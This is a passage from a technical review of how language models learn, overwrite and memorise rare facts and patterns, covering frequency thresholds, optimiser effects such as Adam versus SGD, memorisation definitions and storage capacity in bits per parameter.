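Solving the equation for the frequency rp shows that, when r is small, a fact is stored only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(γ+1), where M is the model's size. The threshold's exponent is one more than the loss exponent, as in Pan and colleagues' theory. Gu and colleagues tested this relation by training models of several sizes on data that included biographies at different frequencies. The loss on web text had an exponent of 0.283, which predicts a threshold exponent of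 1.283. They measured 1.152, which means that doubling the model's size lowered the threshold by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.4.

The same theory implies that when all facts are equally common, the lowest possible loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows, without any threshold. That seems to contradict the sudden improvement in Pan and colleagues' experiment with equally frequent people. One reason may be that researchers usually compare models whose sizes increase by a constant factor, which makes a straight-line fall look flat at first and then steep. Another may be that an ideal learner with room for half the people can store that half completely, while the data gives a real network no basis for choosing which half to store.

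If a model learns a fact only when its frequency exceeds a threshold, then removing some facts should help the model learn the others. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-parameter model. When they kept 56% of the biographies, so that each one could appear more often, accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared too rarely, and accuracy was near zero again. They also added short versions of real Wikipedia biographies, containing just the name, date of birth and occupation. When these summaries were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned twenty times as many facts.

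Thresholds are harder to see in ordinary text because facts there differ in frequency and difficulty, so they don't all reach their thresholds together. The idea is still useful for choosing training data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses it to build a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and data mixture, and reports better predictions than formulas that treat size and mixture separately.

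### Facts in larger models

Tests on real facts agree with the main prediction that larger models know rarer facts. Gu and colleagues tested models on PopQA, about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity above which models answered reliably generally fell as a power of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the same relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many rare facts they know.

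*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked how closely the references matched real publications. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, a simple formula based on model size and the number of publications explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. In the middle of the range, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.08 higher for a topic with ten times as many publications, and about 0.22 higher for a Llama model ten times as large. The number of publications is only a rough measure of frequency, because a topic with more publications also has more facts to remember.

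Smith and colleagues suggest that interference between facts, rather than the allocation of bits, explains their results. In their account, a network represents facts as overlapping patterns of activity and recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference from the others. More frequent facts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. Both explanations predict a frequency threshold that falls with model size, so the results don't show which is right.

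The two explanations differ on what happens when the training data contain more facts than a model can hold. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) compares a learner that chooses which facts to store with one that must fit all of them into the same number of bits. Extra facts never make the selective learner worse, because it can ignore them and guess when asked about them. If a real model gets worse as its data include more facts, finite memory alone cannot be the reason. The cause could be interference during training or a constraint that forces the model to divide its capacity evenly among the facts.

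### Rare words that follow common rules

The theory of Pan and colleagues assumes that facts are independent, so that storing one doesn't help predict another and the bits needed to store them add up. That is reasonable for the birthplaces of invented people but wrong for much of language. Suppose that a rule for forming plurals takes 1,000 bits to store and saves one bit each time it applies. For a single noun that occurs 20 times, the rule would save only 20 bits, but across 50,000 such nouns it applies a million times and saves a million bits. Once the model has the rule, it can predict the plural of a rare noun while storing little extra information. Whether the rule is worth storing therefore depends on how often the rule applies, which can be often even when every word it applies to is rare.

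The rule itself still has to be common enough in the training data for a model to learn it. Gu and colleagues mixed worked examples of calculating a line's slope into web text, with different numbers in each example. Small models learned the method only when the examples made up more than a certain share of the text.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested how well grammatical knowledge carries over to rare words. They started from BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair differing in one grammatical point. They generated new pairs for all 67 of its sentence types, using nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. The common words occurred about 3 to 300 times per million words, and the rarest once per 6 million to 60 million words. In one rare-word pair, jockeys antagonise either "this reformist" or "these reformist".

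Across seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, but average accuracy on the grammar test fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with the rarest. No model lost more than 2.6 percentage points. The models could hardly have relied on remembered word combinations, because with the rarest words, 86% of the grammatically linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large corpus of American English. *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* describes an earlier version of the test, which also found almost no correlation between word frequency and how strongly four smaller models preferred the correct sentence.

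The average doesn't show how much the results varied between kinds of grammar. Accuracy on agreement in number, which is usually visible in the words' endings, hardly changed. It even rose by nine points in sentences where a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, perhaps because common words had offered misleading cues. But accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 14 points. In that test, "weren't readjusted" is correct and "weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" doesn't. No general rule supplies this information, so a model has to store it for each verb. Accuracy also fell where the answer depended on a noun's gender or on whether the noun referred to a living thing. The results therefore fit the idea that a rare word is easier to predict where it follows a common rule than where the model has to store information about that particular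 word.

Some of the decline came from the test sentences. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge 720 pairs, mostly of the types on which the models had done worse. On those types, 97.7% of the speakers' choices were correct with common words and 87.7% with the rarest, and they could not decide on about a third of the rarest pairs. When models classified each sentence as acceptable or not, their accuracy on the same types fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points after the researchers removed the pairs that people found unclear.

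Limited capacity doesn't obviously explain the rest. Larger models should then have lost less accuracy on rare words, but the overall drop was 1.6 points for the Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 0.6 for the one with 7 billion. A shortage of examples isn't an obvious explanation either. Even the rarest words would occur about 16,000 times in a trillion words of text, though that figure is based on the general estimates of word frequency that White and Arase used, not on counts from the models' training data.

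## How rare patterns are overwritten during training

An ideal learner with fixed capacity leaves out a rare pattern when the bits needed to store it would save more if used for other patterns. A real network adjusts its parameters after every batch of text rather than dividing up its bits in advance, so updates for common text can overwrite what it learned from a rare example before it sees another. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models often lose rare patterns this way, even ones they could learn if they trained on nothing else.

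### Loss that more data cannot remove

The argument starts from the scaling formula, loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text. Unlimited data would remove only the last term, leaving a small model with an avoidable loss of A/N^α. If that is more than the avoidable loss of a larger model trained on limited text, the small model can never match the larger one.

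The formula also gives the size at which this happens. If the two exponents are equal and the developer of the larger model has divided the computing budget in the best way, the model term and the data term are equal. The larger model's avoidable loss is then 2A/N_large^α, and a small model with unlimited data can match it only if

N_large/N_small ≤ 2^(1/α).

With α = 0.37, the limit is about 6.5, so a model ten times larger would reach a loss that the smaller one could not reach with any amount of data. Huang and colleagues assume that loss falls faster with model size when data are unlimited, with an exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.34. The formula gives the same exponent whether or not data are limited, but the argument holds with or without this difference.

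Researchers fitted the formula to models with limited training, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for unlimited data. The formula also doesn't identify which patterns the small model misses.

### Which features a small network keeps

Huang and colleagues built an artificial problem with 32 tasks. The input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task is to compute certain weighted combinations of them, called its features. No two tasks share a feature. The network first reduces the input to N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output layer for each task then computes the answer from them. The network is given the task's identity, so the tasks compete only for space in the N numbers.

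A feature's strength, λ, is the squared error that results from leaving it out. If task k makes up a share π_k of the examples, leaving out its j-th feature adds

u_kj = π_k λ_kj

to the average error. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility and prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose two tasks have shares of 92% and 8%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08. A network of width three therefore learns only the common task's features, while a network of width four also learns the rare task's strongest feature. The width-three network would have learned three of the rare task's features if it had trained on that task alone.

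Trained networks followed this ranking closely. In the simplest test, each of the 32 tasks had only one feature, and a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. Extending training from 100,000 to a million steps didn't help a network with the tasks it had left out. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone did not. Networks could learn a strong feature of a rare task before a weak feature of a common one.

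### How common tasks displace a rare one

Utility determines which features the network ends up with, and the gradient shows how it gets there. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that a batch of examples calls for. Huang and colleagues prove that

size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2√(μ₁ δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility of any common feature, and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet captured. If δ falls to a hundredth of its value, the limit falls to a tenth. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, they hardly move its parameters any more, and the remaining width is free for rare tasks.

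This is only an upper limit. In a narrow network, the gradient from the common tasks also vanishes when the network reaches its best setting, even though many common features are still missing. But as soon as a rare example moves the network away from that setting, the gradient reappears and pushes it back.

Whether a rare feature can stay depends on the weakest common feature that the network holds. If μ_N is the utility of the N-th most useful common feature, the critical width is

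N_crit = the smallest N for which μ_N ≤ π_r λ_r,

where π_r λ_r is the utility of the rare feature. In the example with two tasks, the critical width is four. A narrower network can pick up the rare feature for a while, but a common feature with higher utility will replace it.

A network with a single unit shows how quickly this happens. The unit can represent one direction, and training on the common task turns it towards that task's feature. A rare example then tilts it by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare task's feature. If η is the step size, the angle that remains after G steps on the common task is about

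θ_G = θ₀ (1 − 2η)^G.

With η = 0.01, about 13% of the tilt remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 500, so training on the next rare example starts almost from the beginning. With a second unit, each can specialise in one task, and the rare task is no longer lost.

### The gap between rare examples

Rarer tasks usually have longer gaps between examples, so it is hard to tell whether the rarity or the gap causes the overwriting. Huang and colleagues varied the gap while keeping a rare task at about 0.06% of all examples. They withheld the task for a number of steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. With a gap of 1,280 steps, that batch contained about 400 rare examples.

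Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each of these batches but lost it before the next one, while wide networks kept enough to build on. With longer gaps between these batches, every network had learned less of the rare task by the end of training, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. Performance on common tasks hardly changed.

Utility depends only on overall frequency, so it predicts the same result for every gap. The experiment is therefore the paper's best evidence that the course of training matters as well as capacity. However, part of the effect may come from the optimiser. The researchers trained the networks with a version of Adam, which limits how far the parameters move in one step, so 400 examples in one batch change a network much less than 400 examples spread over many batches. This objection doesn't apply to the forgetting between batches, which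 they measured directly.

A model can forget even when it has spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on English and Spanish, then on Spanish alone. To preserve what the model had already learned, they penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself. This almost eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but models trained close to their capacity could not learn anything new without forgetting something old. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting when capacity was not the limit, but required many more training steps.

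### Two invented tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from a nominal 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text. They mixed in examples of two tasks that ordinary documents would not contain.

Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two arbitrary words that indicate whether the first value is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true. In modular addition, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the other two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training, and the other half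 were used to test whether a model had learned the rule.

When a batch of about four million tokens contained 10 to 100 comparison examples, size made little difference to what a model could eventually learn. Models with the same log loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the comparison task, whatever their size, though larger models got there with less data. With only one example per batch, each training pair came up about ten times in the whole run, and the smaller models fell behind one after another as their loss on the task levelled off. At this frequency, larger models also did better for the same amount of computation.

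Modular addition was harder, and only larger models at higher frequencies learned to add pairs they had not seen. They learned this suddenly, through grokking. To see how models of different sizes represented the tasks, the researchers used a frequency of 0.00024% for the comparison task and 0.78% for addition. The larger models learned the relevant features faster in both tasks. For the comparison task, the main feature was a single direction in the first layer's vectors that ordered the 100 tokens by value. Moving a token along this direction in a model that had learned the task changed the answer as expected 96% of the time.

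Longer gaps between examples also hurt the language models. The researchers kept the overall frequency of comparison examples the same but varied the spacing, from one in every batch to 100 at once every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models with the longest gaps ended with a higher loss on the task.

Finally, the researchers measured how much ordinary text interfered with the comparison task. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the task, they computed the gradient over all 10,000 pairs to find the direction that would most improve the task. They then measured how closely each batch's gradient matched that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. When a batch contained task examples, the average similarity was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity varied widely from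 batch to batch.

The swings came mostly from ordinary text. Its gradient had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model, compared with almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. The problem in the small model was more likely that ordinary text moved the same neurons erratically, enough to drown out the signal from the rare examples. It did not consistently push against the task, since the average similarity was positive. Unrelated directions also overlap less by chance in a larger network because it has more dimensions, which may largely explain why there is less interference within large models.

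### Raising the frequency instead of the size

A feature's utility is proportional to the frequency of its task, so developers can get a small model to learn a rare task by including more examples of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than building a larger model, and The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* presents it as a practical alternative to scaling. The experiments on gaps indicate that the examples should also be spread out evenly.

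Increasing a task's share of the training data works only for tasks that a developer knows about and wants to favour. The shares add up to one, so increasing one reduces the others, and in a full network the new feature displaces an old one. Huang and colleagues did not measure the effect on the other tasks. A developer could use the method to teach a medical vocabulary or a programming language, but there are far too many rare items to promote them all. Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies showed the same trade-off, as their model learned more facts after the researchers removed some of the others.

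The two invented tasks also differ from most rare patterns in language. Nothing else in the corpus helps a model learn the secret values, whereas a rare noun usually follows the same grammar as common ones. No other continuation competes with the right answer, because the two tokens almost never occur together in ordinary text. The results therefore apply better to rare items than to minority alternatives such as "whilst". Huang and colleagues note that they did not test larger models, models trained for much longer, or extreme frequencies.

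### Why gradient descent learns rare words slowly

How quickly a network learns rare words also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using one batch at a time. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones.

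Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explained why this matters for rare words. In their simplest illustration, each word has one parameter, and a word with frequency π contributes to the average loss in proportion to π. If gradient descent takes steps of size s, the share of the initial error that remains after t steps is

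(1 − sπ)^t.

In gradient descent, the step size cannot be much larger than 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common word, or the parameter for that word becomes unstable. With a step size of 1/π₁, the network learns the most common word in one step but takes about 700 steps to halve the error on a word a thousand times rarer. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses the sign of each gradient but not its size, so it learns both words equally fast.

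Kunstner and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them. Because rare tokens together make up so much of the text, learning them slowly also slows the fall in average loss.

To show that frequency was the cause, they created the same imbalance in images. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST, so that rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent easily learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both. On other problems, giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD. But imbalance alone is not enough to cause the problem, because gradient descent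 can learn rare classes as quickly as common ones if the examples have almost nothing in common.

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how many training steps a simple model needs to learn to predict each word from the one before. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs for a good fit grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which they estimate makes sign descent about 100 times faster for common vocabulary sizes. Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent, because rare words would contribute little to the loss if frequencies fell more steeply, and the rarest words would not be so far behind the most common ones if frequencies fell more slowly.

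### Later work on optimisers

Later studies agree that SGD can have trouble with rare words but disagree about how much of the gap between SGD and Adam this explains. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD falls behind Adam mainly when batches are large, and that the gap is then widest for rare tokens. With small batches, SGD performed well on equally imbalanced data. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) found gaps on data without a skewed vocabulary, and even on a task with no classes. It concludes that the effect of imbalance depends on the network's design and the training settings. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies a simplified transformer to isolate the effect of imbalance. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) attributes much of the gap to SGD being unable to sustain large effective learning rates, but also proves that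 gradients can differ greatly between common and rare tokens, especially early in training.

Adam doesn't remove the disadvantage of rare patterns. Huang and colleagues observed overwriting in networks trained with a version of Adam, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) argues that adaptive optimisers have their own problem with rare tokens.

A newer optimiser called Muon does better than Adam in some tests. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With SGD, Adam or Muon, the model learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly. On the rare ones, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam.

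Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a sum of independent directions, each with its own size, and sets all the sizes to one before updating the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that a network stores different facts along roughly independent directions, and that a direction's size in the gradient reflects how often the fact occurs. If so, Muon updates common and rare facts at the same rate. Adam instead equalises the update sizes of individual parameters, which has the same effect only if different facts depend on different parameters.

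In a test on ordinary web text, they also found that Muon's advantage came almost entirely from the parts of the network that are thought to store facts. Using Muon for all the attention and feed-forward matrices lowered the validation loss after 10,000 steps from 3.92 to 3.57. Using it only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that pass on content gave 3.59. Using it only for the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to gave 3.89.

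Some of these differences are in how fast a network learns rather than what it can eventually learn. Wang and colleagues found that, in a simple memory with enough room for every fact, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts first grew under every optimiser, then shrank as the network learned them all. A slow optimiser therefore does the most harm when training stops before the network has learned the rare facts as well as the common ones.

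### Neurons that affect rare tokens

Models do retain some rare tokens through training, and three studies from 2025 looked for the neurons that help predict them. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, first reported a small group of neurons with an unusually strong influence on rare tokens. This group formed gradually during training.

In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same researchers examined several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They replaced the output of each neuron in the last feed-forward layer, one at a time, with its average value, recorded how much the loss on rare tokens changed, and ranked the results. For common tokens, influence fell smoothly down the ranking, but for rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had more influence than this smooth decline would predict. The activity of these neurons was also more coordinated than that of randomly chosen neurons.

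The researchers found no special route by which information reached these neurons. Removing a single attention head, one of the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens, changed the neurons' activity no more than removing a random one. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced their activity by 45% to 50%. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, also concludes that the neurons are spread through the layer and don't form a separate module.

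The evidence against clustering is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In all five models studied in *Distributed Specialization*, the neurons scored higher than random neurons on a measure of clustering, often about twice as high. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, but the nonsignificant results in the other four don't rule out clustering.

The neurons' function is also unclear. The researchers measured the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that made rare tokens harder to predict would count as much as one that made them easier to predict. A neuron that shifts probability between common and rare tokens would also rank highly, even if it stored nothing about a particular word. The tests covered only the last layer and excluded the rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently. The results show that trained models process rare and common tokens somewhat differently,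 but not that the neurons protect rare words from being overwritten.

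## What models memorise, and why rare examples are memorised

Training overwrites many rare patterns, but language models still retain some texts that occur only once in their corpus, and a few of these contain someone's address or phone number. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, so a text may count as memorised under one definition but not another. Much of the apparent conflict in this research comes from these differences in definition.

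### Three definitions

Suppose a web page gives the door code of Ines Varga, an invented person, as 4071. In the simplest sense, a model has memorised the code if it can reproduce it verbatim. To test this, a researcher enters the words before the code and checks whether the model continues with 4071. Tests on real corpora usually require a longer match, such as 50 tokens, so that short strings matched by chance don't count.

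Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, instead compares training with and without the example:

mem = Pr[h(x) = y after training with (x, y)] − Pr[h(x) = y after training without (x, y)].

Here x is the input, y is its correct answer, and h is the trained model. Feldman counts the answer as memorised if the difference exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count bits. Unintended memorisation is the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what general knowledge of the data source would give. For one text x, they estimate it as

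mem_U(x) = max(0, log₂(1/P_ref(x)) − log₂(1/P(x))),

where P is the trained model and P_ref is a reference model that stands for general knowledge. The ideal reference would be the process that produced the data. For ordinary text, they used a model that had trained on more text from the same source. The underlying quantity is H(X|θ) − H(X|θ, θ̂), which is how much the trained model θ̂ reduces the uncertainty about its training data for someone who already knows the true source θ.

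The table applies all three definitions to the door code, using invented probabilities. The last column is the unintended memorisation.

| Situation | Probability of 4071 after training | After training without one page | Under the reference | Verbatim? | Difference | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page has the code, and the model has partly learned it | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | No | 0.02 | 7.6 |
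| One page has the code, and the model has learned it well | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.90 | 13.1 |
| Fifty pages have the code | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | Yes | 0 | 13.2 |
| The page is counting: 4068, 4069, 4070 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model's most likely answer is a different code, so it fails the verbatim test. But it has stored more than half of the code's 13.3 bits, and someone who sampled its answer repeatedly would see 4071 about once in 50 attempts. In the third row, removing one page changes nothing because 49 others remain. In the last row, the model could have continued the pattern without seeing the page, so only the verbatim test counts the continuation as memorisation.

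### How many bits a parameter can hold

With ordinary text, it is hard to separate what a model has memorised from what it has learned about language. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model could encode it in fewer bits only by memorising some of it. As they added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

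Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the strings.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still increasing slowly. The final figure is equivalent to about 12,400 complete strings.

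A model with 8 billion parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that would be about 0.002 bits per token, or two bits for a document of 1,000 tokens, so the model can memorise only a tiny part of its corpus.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. While the dataset was small enough to fit within the models' capacity, the models stored details of particular texts. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. We would expect this if general patterns and the details of single texts compete for capacity.

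But spare capacity doesn't always lead to memorisation. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 answers containing about 43,000 bits, which they estimated a model with 55,000 parameters could memorise. Yet somewhat larger models learned the general rule without memorising the answers first. Grokking, in which a model generalises only after memorising, first appeared near the model size at which memorising random answers became faster than learning the rule. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual sizes was 0.99, although the actual size was typically about a third smaller.

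They also found that memorisation slows sharply as a model fills up. If f is the share of its capacity that the data would take up, the number of passes through the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f).

Filling a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes, and filling half took about 3,100. In ordinary pretraining, a model trains on most texts only once or a few times, so it may store much less about them than its capacity allows.

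### Why the estimates differ

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models could store using biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They calculated the smallest number of bits a model would need to recall the facts as accurately as it did, and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye later estimated a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter.

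| Study | What counts as stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random strings | A million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Every token of random strings | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random answer per example | Up to 5,000 passes, with early stopping | 0.785 |

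The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Every token of a random string adds 11 bits to the total. In the biographies, only the facts count, although the model also has to learn the wording of the sentences. In Song and Ye's experiment, each example adds one answer of about 6.8 bits, and the network has to distinguish thousands of random inputs to give the right answer.

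How much a model stores also depends on how it is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, both of which make memorisation harder. Their capacity estimate also came from very small networks, with about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, and they did not measure how much each of these choices lowered the result.

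Where parameters are in a model also affects how much they can store. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. With about 37,000 parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers stored 2.03.

These figures describe how much a model stored under particular training conditions, so they are lower limits on what it could store. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained for too short a time and tuned their settings too little. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times. The smallest width needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

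A network still can't store exponentially more facts than it has parameters. Each random fact contains a certain amount of information, and a parameter of fixed precision can hold only so many bits, so the total number of parameters must eventually grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, the table of token vectors also grew with the vocabulary, and they counted it separately from the layers.

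Models have less capacity for isolated facts when they are trained on real data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of uninformative text with one part of biographies, their model stored 20 times less about the people after 100 exposures to each fact. Adding a marker to the biographies, similar to a website's name, reduced this drop to a factor of two. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* argues that structured knowledge takes up much of a model's capacity, so the capacity left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count.

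### Why the best accuracy requires memorising single examples

Feldman showed that memorising an example that occurs only once can be necessary for the best accuracy on new data, even though it looks wasteful when capacity is scarce.

The argument starts from the observation that most categories contain many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, vary in species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear only once in a collection of photographs.

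Suppose the right label for such a photograph can't be inferred from the rest of the collection. Memorising the label will help with other photographs of the same kind if their subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, but it will almost never be useful if the subpopulation is far rarer. A learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so to do well on the useful cases it has to memorise the useless ones as well.

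Feldman proved that

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that did so.

For 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. This means that a subpopulation that appeared once in the training data would appear, on average, about 0.47 times in the next 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Feldman calculates that failing to fit them would raise a learner's error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten classes. If the frequencies had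 no long tail, and nearly all subpopulations were either much more common or much rarer than 1/n, τ₁ would be negligible and memorising single examples would have almost no benefit.

The same reasoning can apply to wrong labels. A learner cannot tell that an example is mislabelled if it has seen nothing similar, so it should memorise the label as long as labels are more often right than wrong.

Differential privacy provides some evidence for this account. This training method limits how much any single example can affect the model, so it also limits memorisation. Feldman cites a study in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. These losses fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from examples that were the only ones of their kind.

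*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that models tend to memorise all tail examples, though only some of them help with any test example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another review, doubts how far the proofs extend to typical datasets. The theory assumes that the rest of the data don't help with a rare example. This assumption fails for rare words that follow common rules, so the theory fits arbitrary facts, such as a birthplace or a door code, much better.

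### Irrelevant details and new combinations

Feldman's result concerns labels, which contain only a few bits. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved that achieving the best accuracy can require a model to store nearly everything about an example, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their problems, every example is a list of d yes-or-no features. Examples from the same group share the values of a few defining features, and the remaining features are random. With only one example of a group, a learner cannot tell which features define it. A new example from that group matches the first on all the defining features and on about half of the others, so the learner has to compare the whole list. It therefore needs to store a number of bits proportional to d for most examples that are the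 only one from their group.

The more examples of a group a model sees, the less it has to memorise, because it can rule out any feature that varies within the group as irrelevant. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how quickly this happens in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In Brown and colleagues' problem, each additional example of a group divides the necessary memorisation by about four. In another problem, where the groups are clouds of points around different centres, ten times as many examples divide it by ten. A model therefore has to memorise the most detail about each of the rarest groups.

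Memorised examples can also help with cases unlike any in the training data. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) studies models that add up the contributions of separate features. Suppose an example contains two common features, worth 3 and 4, and a rare one, and the total is 12. A model that has already learned the values of the common features can learn from this example that the rare one is worth 5. If it learns the value of another rare feature from a different example, it can predict the total for the two rare features together, even though they never appeared together in training.

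One experiment tested this idea by training neural networks to add the values shown in three images. Some of the images were handwritten characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before adding could handle new examples containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks with strong weight decay, which prevented memorisation, did much worse, as did networks that processed all three images together. The successful networks had a design suited to addition, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models benefit from memorisation in this way.

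### Memorisation and compression

People often describe memorisation as the opposite of compression, because a good compressor stores a rule instead of a list of examples. The two-part code partly supports this view, since storing an isolated fact that occurs only once takes at least as many bits as it saves.

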